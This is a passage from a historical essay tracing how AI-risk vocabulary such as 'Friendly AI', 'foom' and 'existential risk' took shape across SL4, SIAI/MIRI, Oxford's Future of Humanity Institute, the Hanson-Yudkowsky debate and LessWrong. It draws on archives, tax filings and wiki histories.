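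The archives support much of the member's account. SL4 came out of the Extropians list, its first scheduled chat took place two years after its first message, and people argued about whether AI would be friendly. The member also remembers that what Yudkowsky meant by Friendly AI "got clearer over time". That fits the sequence from a quotation in September 2000 to a long document in 2001.

The member's account also differs from the archives. It leaves out the Singularitarians list and places the start of the Singularity Institute vaguely after the move to IRC, although the institute opened in 2000. The member recalls that Yudkowsky said AI was dangerous by default, but the messages of September 2000 show a less settled position. He may have argued this on SL4 later, or his later fame for the view may have influenced the member's memory. The member also ties shock levels to what people know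 about, which is one of the readings Yudkowsky had tried to correct in 2000.

Later writers tell a similar story about origins. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, traces rationalism, cryptocurrencies, effective altruism and the current debate about AI risk back to the Extropians list. A co-founder of the Extropy Institute, writing in the Roots of Progress newsletter, goes further and says that from the early 1990s the list was discussing many ideas that people now consider prophetic. They may well be right, but they all start from movements that succeeded and look back for the source. That approach can leave out other subjects, such as dietary supplements, that seem just as prominent in the August 2000 index.

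The co-founder's claim also can't be checked, because nobody archived the messages from the early 1990s. Another writer, who read the old messages, was constantly surprised at how much of the modern debate about AI and existential risk the Extropians had already covered in 1996. But the surviving archive begins at about that date, so we can't tell from it whether the arguments were new that year or members had been repeating them since 1991.

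## The research institutes, from their own records

While Yudkowsky ran SL4, he also worked for SIAI, which as an American charity had to file accounts with the tax authorities. Those filings, together with mission statements, newsletters and archived websites, give a fairly good picture of SIAI's money, staff and stated aims. One of FHI's researchers wrote a long final report on the institute. Such records are much weaker evidence of where ideas came from, because an institute can list a concept among its achievements without having invented it, as FHI did.

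### From building an AI to preventing harm from one

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded SIAI on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose they gave on tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". When SIAI obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. SIAI was also beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects. That July it started developing Flare, a programming language to help build the seed AI, but cancelled it in 2003.

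Burden and colleagues write that SIAI later moved from trying to create advanced AI to addressing its dangers, but that exactly when is unclear. The records narrow this down. Yudkowsky's views changed first. The timeline dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003, which fits his unsettled messages to the Extropians in September 2000. But this only gave him a reason to build an AI more carefully, and SIAI still intended to build one.

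In May 2007 the institute's mission became "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. That September Goertzel, who had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4, became SIAI's director of research. In 2008 the institute helped to start his OpenCog project to develop an architecture for general AI. Google's summer programme for student programmers supported eleven interns on the project. The institute's involvement in OpenCog suggests that it had not given up on building AI.

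The 2010 wording instead has SIAI "develop the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster a community of researchers, and "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Goertzel's work on OpenCog at the institute also lasted until 2010, so that year is the best single date for the shift, although the shift was never complete. The 2013 mission statement starts with ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, whoever creates it, but ends with a promise to "implement" such an intelligence "as necessary".

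Later summaries can obscure this history, including the founders' plan to build a machine more intelligent than humans. For example, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has funded the institute since 2016, says the institute's founding mission was to "help humanity prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence".

SIAI, which had popularised the term "Friendly AI", replaced "Friendly" in its mission statement with "safe" and "stable" in 2007. It left the term out of the mission for at least six years but kept using it in its daily work. In December 2011 it launched a website called Friendly-AI.com, and in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says he needs to describe a number of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

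### Money, staff and the Singularity Summits

SIAI had no executive director for most of its first four years. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed a director and bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. Tyler Emerson took the job in March 2004, and the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That winter the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000, and he joined the board of advisers in February 2006. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match $125,000 in the winter of 2010. The *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as key funders of the early field.

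MIRI also had many small donors. *Transparency and Financials* gives a total of 4,488 distinct donors since 2000. At least four of the major donors in 2013 first came across the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects filings going back to 2001, but the extracted figures start only in 2010, after most of the activity on the lists. The table gives these figures in thousands of dollars. "Pay" combines executives' compensation with other salaries, and "programme income" is what the institute earned from its activities, excluding donations.

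| Year | Revenue | Spending | Pay | Programme income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 915 | 645 | 201 | 159 |
| 2011 | 946 | 956 | 321 | 282 |
| 2012 | 1,634 | 1,314 | 428 | 295 |
| 2013 | 1,722 | 702 | 301 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1,128 | 948 | 438 | 7 |
| 2015 | 1,659 | 1,653 | 629 | 22 |
| 2017 | 5,938 | 2,123 | 1,166 | 12 |

The institute was small. In 2010 it paid about $201,000 in wages, all to executives. In 2014 Yudkowsky earned $103,120 and Muehlhauser, the executive director, earned $67,000. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of what the institute spent in 2010. She was chief compliance officer by the end of 2009.

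The Singularity Summit was SIAI's main public event. The institute held the first at Stanford on 13 May 2006 and then one every year until October 2012, always in the Bay Area or New York. Speakers at the last one included Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. The programme income in the table presumably came mostly from Summit tickets, because it almost vanished once SIAI had sold the event. Spending fell by nearly half in 2013, while revenue rose slightly. Part of the drop came from SIAI's courses on clear thinking moving to a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality. A large share of the budget before 2013 evidently went on things other than AI research.

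The price of the Summit is not listed in the filings. SIAI reported $332,324 from sales of assets in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, and one or both figures may include the proceeds. The same line has a loss of $129,329 for 2014, after the Summit had been sold, so at least some of these entries must concern other assets, perhaps investments.

### GiveWell's assessment

The most thorough outside review came from GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In June 2010, co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He said he was open to changing his mind in either direction and planned to attend that year's Summit.

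In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from SIAI and asked them to lay out everything the institute was doing. The first item in his published notes (Karnofsky 2011) is a "Persistent Problems Group", for which Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, wanted to assemble well-known experts to make sense of the academic literature on popular and poorly understood topics such as nutrition. Karnofsky questioned what this had to do with existential risk from AI. He then discussed SIAI at length with Tallinn, beginning with a phone call that also included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

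The full assessment, *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), appeared on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. Karnofsky thought SIAI's claims about the importance of its work were both wrong and poorly argued, and that the work might even make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that the institute had the right structure and people. He warned that this part of the post carried some risk, since GiveWell's standard criteria had usually let it be frank about charities without seeming personal. A LessWrong member reposted the passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* and proposed a separate thread for each objection, because the original was so long that nobody could keep track of the discussion.

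Some people defended donations to SIAI by arguing that even a small chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal. Karnofsky rejected this argument and noted that SIAI's own representatives didn't rely on it. They thought people should support the institute only if its arguments were strong and it worked effectively, so SIAI had to defend itself on the points he had criticised.

Karnofsky's (2012) post opens with Muehlhauser's response to a draft. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or mistaken but never answered by SIAI in clear written arguments. He included among the unanswered complaints the objection about "tool" AI, a system that works out options and shows them to a person instead of acting on them. Karnofsky counted the reply significantly in SIAI's favour. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both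 posted fuller responses by September.

Twelve years after its founding, SIAI had plenty of terms, but its director, Muehlhauser, conceded that it had not set out clear answers to some of the main objections. Regular readers of the lists may have picked up those answers from years of scattered messages, but an outside donor could not be expected to have done so.

SIAI soon looked more like a research institute. It started monthly newsletters in August 2012 and held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced a fundraiser for its research programme, in which major donors would match gifts up to $115,000. Karnofsky's criticism may have sped up the change, but Muehlhauser had become director six months before the criticism was published and was already talking about moving from advocacy to research.

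Karnofsky kept in touch with the institute without adopting all of its language. At the start of *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Muehlhauser asks for his views on "x-risk". Karnofsky replies that he calls them "GCRs", short for global catastrophic risks, and that being interested in GCRs is the right answer. He was sceptical of a very sharp distinction between the two. His preference mattered more than most people's because he went on to help found Open Philanthropy, which gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.

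### Giving up the word "Singularity"

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a teaching organisation, announced that it was acquiring the Summit. As part of the deal SIAI agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. On 30 January 2013 SIAI announced that it was now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2013). The overview in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the renaming in 2012, as Burden and colleagues do, probably because the agreement dates from that December. The timeline's detailed entry gives the correct day.

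The announcement gives other reasons for the choice. In the staff's market research, researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's activities can change over time. The staff therefore decided that the new name's generality was "a feature, not a bug", and pointed to equally general names such as the Stanford AI Laboratory. When the institute moved to its new website a month later, MIRI (2013) explained that the design reflected a recent shift away from "movement-building".

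The field's oldest institute dropped "Singularity" from its name because of a business deal and recruitment needs. The word had at least two competing meanings by then, but the institute did not mention them in its announcement. Another organisation's stronger claim to the brand was a large part of the reason the term declined, though someone who tracked the decline only through research papers might well credit growing agreement among scholars.

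The announcement also told supporters that the mission remained the same, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". That fairly describes the previous three years, but not the plan to build the first transhuman AI.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 as a three-year project, and it lasted nearly nineteen years. The main source is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who worked there from its early days, calls the report an oral history that is neither unbiased nor complete. He is most surprised that the institute started at all, because academic funders like a known track record and a clear home discipline, and FHI had neither.

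The entrepreneur James Martin made the Future of Humanity Institute possible through the Oxford school that bore his name, which provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and a further £1.2 million for the next few years. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for joint research into whether insurers were putting themselves at risk by all relying on the same catastrophe models. With private donations, the institute's funding came to a little over £4 million by 2016. SIAI, which had no university behind it, took in $1.6 million in 2012 alone, so it was probably the richer of the two for a time.

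After *Superintelligence*, Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI had passed $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute grew from a director and three salaried researchers to about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

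Early on, between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI's members produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Much of this had little to do with AI. FHI's first major project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg admits that researchers sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI became a main subject only around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. So FHI worked mostly on other topics for about half of the era in which Burden and colleagues say the vocabulary became more standard.

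Oxford gave people with unusual interests a stable place to work and some respectability. But in the early years they felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", and the panels that appointed new staff included outsiders who had to be able to follow the candidates' work. Sandberg presents these constraints as a drawback, but they may have done more to standardise terms than the mailing lists could, since a journal article needs a stated thesis and usually a name for it, and nobody on SL4 had to provide either. Sandberg writes that FHI "formalized many discussions in the nascent AI safety community", citing the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Bostrom set out both in a 2012 article.

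Terms also spread before publication. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind gave a talk and the organisers passed round an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed later drafts. Muehlhauser was using "perverse instantiation" and "treacherous turn" on LessWrong before the book came out, and the drafts are a likely source. Somebody at DeepMind could also have learned the terms from a draft, without reading a forum.

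Sandberg is less reliable on where concepts originated. His list of ideas "originally invented at FHI" includes existential risk, "astronomical waste" (the value lost while humanity delays settling the universe) and "differential technological development" (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones). Bostrom had published all three by 2003, two years before he founded FHI, and Sandberg describes the paper on astronomical waste as "pre-FHI" elsewhere in the same report.

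FHI's mission statements are also poor evidence of its vocabulary. Sandberg reprints versions from eight years between 2005 and 2020. They describe work on "big picture questions", "crucial considerations" and a "flourishing" future, but none of them mentions AI or existential risk, even though FHI's director had introduced the term "existential risk".

### The closure of FHI

Sandberg attributes the end of FHI to "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a joke unit of work, the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the effort it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and much of its record 2018 grant remained unspent. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's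 restrictions. Other researchers left too. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

This is only FHI's side. Sandberg does not report the faculty's reasons for the freeze or the closure, and press coverage such as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* took its explanation from his report. He is fairly candid about FHI's failings, and his list of them gives some idea of what the faculty may have disliked. He says that the institute did not invest enough in university politics, kept its informal structure for too long as it grew, and made several serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford because its members misjudged how people would take a message.

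### The same people in different places

The institutes and the mailing lists shared much of their membership. SIAI's website hosted the Singularitarians list, with a note that Yudkowsky controlled it as an individual. SIAI also sponsored the transhumanists' annual conference in 2004 and 2005. Wei Dai, who later saved part of the SL4 archive, attended a cryptography workshop at FHI in 2016.

Yudkowsky wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and spoke at FHI's conference on the same subject that year. Robin Hanson, who started the blog Overcoming Bias, was a research associate of FHI. Many of SIAI's visiting fellows first heard of the institute through LessWrong, which grew out of Overcoming Bias. In December 2012, staff from FHI and SIAI, which later became MIRI, discussed their plans over breakfast after a conference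 in Oxford.

Through these links, a term could easily have passed from a list to one institute and then to another. The links also make a word's use at both SIAI and FHI weaker evidence of standardisation. Bostrom and Yudkowsky might simply have read each other's work, so the shared word does not show that two independent groups agreed on a term.

The later centres came at least partly out of the same network. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) existed by 2012. Sandberg dates Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to 2012, while the *Timeline of AI safety* gives 2013, perhaps because it was planned in one year and launched in the next. CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. The Future of Life Institute started in 2014, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from its first round of grants a year later. ProPublica's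 *Future Of Life Institute* puts the institute's 2024 revenue at $21.3 million, about fourteen times MIRI's that year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had given the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in 2013. Of these four centres, only CSER has "existential risk" in its name. GCRI uses "global catastrophic risk", the term Karnofsky preferred, and none of the four uses "Singularity" or "Friendly".

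## Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the wiki

Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in 2006 as an FHI blog with many authors. The *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of 21 contributors, including Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. They wrote about cognitive biases, the systematic mistakes that human minds make, with what the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* calls "a bit of Artificial Intelligence now and then". Hanson preferred to call the site a forum. In a remark reprinted in Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com*, he explained that bloggers write for other people, whereas he and the other contributors were mainly talking to each other.

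Overcoming Bias soon became a blog in his sense anyway. By November 2008 it had more than 250,000 pageviews a month, and one reader called it the "Robin and Eliezer show".

The LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* attributes Yudkowsky's move away from email to his frustration with SL4, where he thought people could not reason in ways that seemed obvious to him. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided that he first had to teach people to think well enough to help him. Volunteers wrote this account later, and it dates the start of SL4 to "around 2001", a year too late. The page's revision history on LessWrong appears to show an editor replacing the vaguer "Prior to that" with the wrong date.

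A blog was also easier to join than a mailing list, since nobody had to subscribe before reading or replying.

For much of this period Yudkowsky posted every day. He grouped the posts into what became known as the Sequences, which the EA Forum describes as thematic collections to be read in a specific order. They later became a book, *Rationality: A-Z*. Each post relied on earlier ones and linked to them, and readers began to do the same. In October 2008, for example, the blogger nameandnature (2008) was working through the archives and citing old posts in comments on new ones.

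### The debate over a fast takeoff

In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about how suddenly AI might overtake humanity. MIRI later published the posts, with many of the two men's comments, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability. The debate is a good test of the vocabulary because the two men had shared a blog for two years and took each other seriously.

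Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its risks were almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-programmed AI might go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

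Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor. The closest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community. He also argued that no team stays far ahead for long because rivals copy each other.

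Hanson did expect very fast growth. Based on the arrival of humans, farming and industry, he predicted another transition, after which the world economy might double in a week to a month. He thought the most likely cause would be "ems", computer emulations of specific human brains. But he expected the growth to be spread across an economy.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection had produced brains and brains had produced technology, but technology had hardly begun to redesign the brain. He thought an AI that could rewrite its own program would remove that limit and make Good's intelligence explosion possible. He expected such an AI either to stall or to improve very quickly, and thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely.

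He illustrated this with a model in which human researchers make computing power, P, grow exponentially, so that dP/dt = P in suitable units. If the researchers themselves run on the newest computers, they think P times as fast, so dP/dt = P². The solution is P = 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at the finite time C. (Yudkowsky wrote the model in terms of the logarithm of P.) He didn't expect real computers to follow this curve to infinity, but he thought it would be odd for progress to stay exponential once computers were doing the research.

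Hanson replied that anyone can produce such a curve by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies dozens of factors affect one another, and the total usually grows exponentially. Yudkowsky argued that returns do not diminish much on the way to human intelligence, since the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Hanson found this evidence far from sufficient.

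Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull ahead of all the others because AIs with different designs would find it hard to share what they had learned. AI programs in 2008 rarely exchanged learned knowledge, so he expected one AI's improvements not to spread to others. Hanson imagined developers who used common standards and traded the contents of their systems. The whole sector might then grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. These predictions were opposites, and no change of wording would have reconciled them.

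### Where the words got in the way

Some of the trouble was over the meaning of words. On 16 November Hanson published "Friendliness Factors", about what lets one competitor dominate the others, and called an innovation "unfriendly" if it led to such dominance. Yudkowsky objected that this "simply isn't the way I use the word". For him a mind could be far more powerful than everyone else and still be Friendly, depending on its goals. Hanson apologised and rewrote the sentence. In 2000 Yudkowsky had given way when the Extropians misused "shock level". Unlike the sender of an email, a blogger could correct the text that later readers would see.

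The ambiguity of "singularity" was harder to fix, because Hanson's use of the word was part of his argument. He applied it to the rise of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and expected the next singularity to resemble these earlier ones. Yudkowsky replied that using one word for all of them and for self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

Hanson said repeatedly that the sticking point in his debate with Yudkowsky was "locality", meaning whether growth would happen inside one system. The foreword to the book instead says the debate was about whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly, "a.k.a. 'foom'". A newcomer who learned the word there would have misunderstood the debate, because speed was not the main disagreement. Yudkowsky even described Hanson's scenario as a "collective FOOM" of the whole economy, and said that a foom lasting two years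 would serve his own argument nearly as well as one lasting a week.

"Optimization" was Yudkowsky's most important technical term. He meant the power to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities, as natural selection does when it produces a cat or an engineer does when designing a car. He distinguished improvements to the products from rarer "meta-level" improvements to the process that makes them, such as sex in evolution or science in human history. Hanson tried to translate this into economics, where researchers already separate changes that raise output from changes that raise its rate of growth. Once he had worked out what the term implied, he could test the theory against history. He objected that if meta-level changes mattered most, writing should have driven the farming revolution, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

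Hanson and Yudkowsky even understood "intelligence" differently. When they debated in person in 2011, Hanson compared it to the "betterness" of New York, which consists of thousands of little things, while Yudkowsky compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. On Hanson's view, an AI has no single thing to improve, so accepting either comparison nearly settles the debate. The audience favoured Yudkowsky's side by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson's by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided.

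### Hanson's complaint about untested abstractions

More broadly, Hanson criticised Yudkowsky for relying on concepts of his own that few other analysts had adopted or tried on varied cases. New abstractions are easy to invent, he argued, so people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to remote ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Growth economists, by contrast, had spent decades checking their concepts against data and against each other.

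Yudkowsky replied that many abstractions can fit the same historical data equally well. The steady improvement of computer chips, for example, might depend on the passage of time, on rising investment, or on the work of researchers who think at human speed. The choice among these matters enormously, but only once the researchers are no longer human. He also asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence.

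Yudkowsky then questioned whether Hanson applied the rule evenly. Hanson's own model of an economy with machine workers had computers making labour cheaper, but it left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson answered that economists normally start with a single quantity of labour that combines the number of workers with their speed and training. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many people can't do what the original number could do in a hundred times as many years. He asked Hanson what criterion made one model count as tested and the other not. He added that if Hanson ruled out every idea about redesigned minds as untested, "it doesn't leave me with much to talk about".

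I think Yudkowsky was right that Hanson's preferred concepts were also untested in the case that mattered, but his answers don't solve the problem of a private vocabulary. Hanson noted that most readers of the blog could not judge which model had been better tested. They could at least ask an economist about "labour" or "growth", but to understand "optimization" in Yudkowsky's special sense, they mostly had to ask him.

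He knew that the argument required a lot of reading. In June 2008 he apologised for having to introduce "optimization process" briefly, before he had written the posts explaining it. In December he complained that he had said the same thing about Friendly AI "over and over", and suspected that his co-blogger, Hanson, had not read all the posts on how it was supposed to work. If Hanson hadn't read them all, casual readers probably hadn't either.

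### The move to LessWrong

In *Whither OB?*, posted during the debate's first week, Yudkowsky wrote that he and Hanson both planned to post less, and asked readers what should become of the blog. The options were to recruit more authors, turn the blog into a community site, or close it and keep the archive. He favoured keeping Overcoming Bias open and starting a separate site where anyone could post and readers could vote. The blog's most popular post had come from a reader, Kai Chang, who wrote about a professor who put one false statement into every lecture. FHI and SIAI had both offered to pay for software if necessary.

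Readers were divided. Some complained that good questions disappeared into the later pages of comments. Others expected voting to produce groupthink, and one imagined a biblical literalist getting friends to vote for posts about the temptations of Satan. Quite a few said they already could not keep up with the posts. One reader had spent two weeks of free time reading the whole archive and couldn't understand why others had not.

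LessWrong, the forum most associated with the vocabulary of AI risk, opened in test form on 26 February 2009. Members could post from 5 March, and the wiki followed a week later. Yudkowsky's old posts moved to the new site as its first material, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The *Timeline of the rationality community* also lists, among the events it has yet to cover, a ban on discussing SIAI and Friendly AI when LessWrong began.

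### How the format could fix a term

On a mailing list, a subscriber who met an unfamiliar word had to ask what it meant or search the archive for the message that had introduced it. On LessWrong, the post that defined a term had a permanent address, so later writers could link to it instead of explaining the term. Newcomers who followed the link all read the same original definition.

Readers voted on posts and comments, which made some definitions more prominent than others. The votes showed newcomers what other members valued and gave writers a reason to avoid posts that seemed confused or repeated earlier ones. This probably encouraged people to learn the existing terms before proposing new ones. Voting could also reward familiar jargon whether or not it was useful.

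The wiki then let readers learn a term without reading the post that discussed it. In the LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles*, volunteers listed each post beside any concepts it dealt with. Anna Salamon's "The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice", for example, is listed with "Epistemic hygiene". Some posts have no concept beside them, so the volunteers evidently didn't try to find a term for everything.

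Volunteers also condensed the posts. *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries*, by PeerInfinity, Unnamed and Wellthisisaninconvenience, reduced many of them to a few sentences each. Zahra (2009) set out on his own blog to write one sentence for each of a batch of Yudkowsky's posts. Such summaries spread the terms to people who would never read hundreds of essays, but these readers learned the conclusions better than the reasons for them.

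The Sequences gave newcomers a reading list in a set order, which SL4 had never had. Longtime members could assume that serious participants had read them, or at least should have.

### "Friendly AI" from post to wiki entry

By the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky was using "Friendly" and "unFriendly" as settled terms and correcting Hanson's usage. LessWrong's archive preserves the talk page for the wiki's entry on Friendly AI from late 2009 and 2010. Editors discussing the entry there used "FAI" and "uFAI" without explanation, so the abbreviations were already routine among them.

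In November 2009 Vladimir Nesov complained that the entry was opaque and took too much for granted. He wanted an introduction that people could link to from elsewhere on the web. Zack M. Davis had already suggested merging the entries on Friendly and Unfriendly AI. Nesov restored the second entry after the merger because he thought one should explain what makes an AI Friendly and the other why an arbitrary AI is dangerous.

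Davis also wanted everyone to write "unFriendly" with a capital F. Nesov thought the question wasn't worth caring about. An editor called Wedrifid thought it mattered a great deal, because confusing the technical term with ordinary unfriendliness was the kind of mistake that "could well leave humanity extinct". Davis settled it by asking Yudkowsky at a meetup. As Davis recalled, Yudkowsky favoured the capital but said that Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, had the final say if people still disagreed.

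This is the clearest case so far of the community deliberately standardising a term, and it supports what Burden and colleagues wrote. It also shows who had authority. The wiki was open to volunteers, but when they could not agree on a spelling, they turned to the man who had coined the word and the head of his institute.

The editors did less well with the definition. The entry defined a Friendly AI as one that "has a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". A contributor signing as Anonym objected that this would include an AI that did good by luck. Davis agreed to change it, but Nesov changed it back, arguing that the impossibility of succeeding by luck was a conclusion and did not belong in the definition. Six months later Anonym described an AI that would meet the definition half the time, because it tosses a coin and destroys humanity on heads but solves a mathematical problem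 on tails.

Nesov replied that people should judge such a system by what they expect from it beforehand. Anonym said this was exactly the point. Nesov called the wording a simplification and invited improvements, provided they didn't make the idea harder to explain.

The surviving 2014 version defines a Friendly AI as a superintelligence that "produces good, beneficial outcomes rather than harmful ones". Anonym's objection applies to that definition too. The entry had also narrowed the term to exclude AIs too weak to count as superintelligences, and offered "Proto-Friendly AI" for those that might become Friendly later. Members had a standard spelling, two abbreviations and a page to link to, but the definition was still loose and changing. Other writers used the term anyway, and the entry links to posts by Muehlhauser and Paul Christiano with "Friendly" or "Friendliness" in their titles.

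### Readers, decline and relaunch

At its peak LessWrong had over 15,000 pageviews a day, according to the LessWrong Wiki. That is a little under twice the rate Yudkowsky reported for Overcoming Bias, so the older blog already had a large share of the eventual audience.

LessWrong's user surveys are a poor guide to how many people read the site. The Longterm Wiki lists about 3,000 respondents for 2016 and 558 for 2023. Yet activity on the site was near its low point in 2016 and had recovered by 2023, so the number of replies evidently depends on other things, such as how widely people shared the survey. The totals also don't show how many people came through LessWrong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers.

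Many core members stopped posting around 2013. The LessWrong Wiki mentions that an in-person community was growing in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that some writers wanted to develop their own voice without asking whether a subject suited LessWrong. One of these writers, Scott Alexander, started the blog Slate Star Codex in February 2013. By then, MIRI had enough supporters for Yudkowsky to return to research.

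Downvotes were meant to warn readers about bad posts, but some members also used them to pursue grudges. In July 2014 the moderators banned a member for mass-downvoting certain users' posts, and in December 2015 they banned another account for downvoting people in retaliation. A year later they temporarily disabled downvotes for everyone.

*A Brief History of LessWrong* describes a steady decline in 2015 and 2016 that led some people to declare the site dead. Oliver Habryka's team took over in 2017 and opened a rebuilt version for public testing that September. The site now had full-time developers for the first time. Activity recovered, and in 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure, according to the EA Forum.

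The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for AI safety research, closely connected to LessWrong. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly, which partly restores the vetting Yudkowsky used for his Singularitarians list in 1999. It shares many wiki entries with LessWrong. One entry condenses Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* into a few pages and keeps terms such as "external reference semantics" that researchers would otherwise rarely see.

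### Reading the forum's records

LessWrong's records are better than those of the lists because they show how readers responded. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, lists posts by date with their points and number of comments. Yudkowsky's "Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story", from February 2009, has 38 points and 414 comments, while "About Less Wrong", from two days earlier, has 57 points and three comments. Measuring influence by comments alone would badly underrate the earlier post, which people presumably read and approved of without commenting.

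Silent readers are as hard to trace as they were on the lists, and people who gave up on the site rarely explained why. One reader who replied to *Whither OB?* thanked the authors for changing "my outlook on life, logic, and the world", and explained that he or she usually commented only to disagree. If that was common, the comments make readers look more critical than they were.

First uses are also hard to establish from the published dates. The debate book dates Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" to 10 November 2008, which would make it the earliest "foom" in the collection, but that date must be wrong because the post opens by quoting something Hanson wrote on 18 November. Yudkowsky wrote "Life Go FOOM" in a comment on a post of 19 November, and it is unclear from the book which of them used the word first. Neither explained it, so both probably expected readers to know it already.

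Later editing is a bigger problem. The page history of the wiki's entry on *Overcoming Bias* shows an editor changing Yudkowsky's employer from SIAI to MIRI, although it did not yet have that name when he wrote for the blog. The debate book doesn't mark such changes, and warns only of "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations". In the book, a post from December 2008 refers to "Less Wrong sequences", more than two months before LessWrong opened. Another, from June 2008, is titled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", but its original web address still contains "optimization and the singularity". A search of the book would wrongly suggest that Yudkowsky already preferred "intelligence explosion" in 2008.

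## How the founding texts defined their terms, 2001 to 2014

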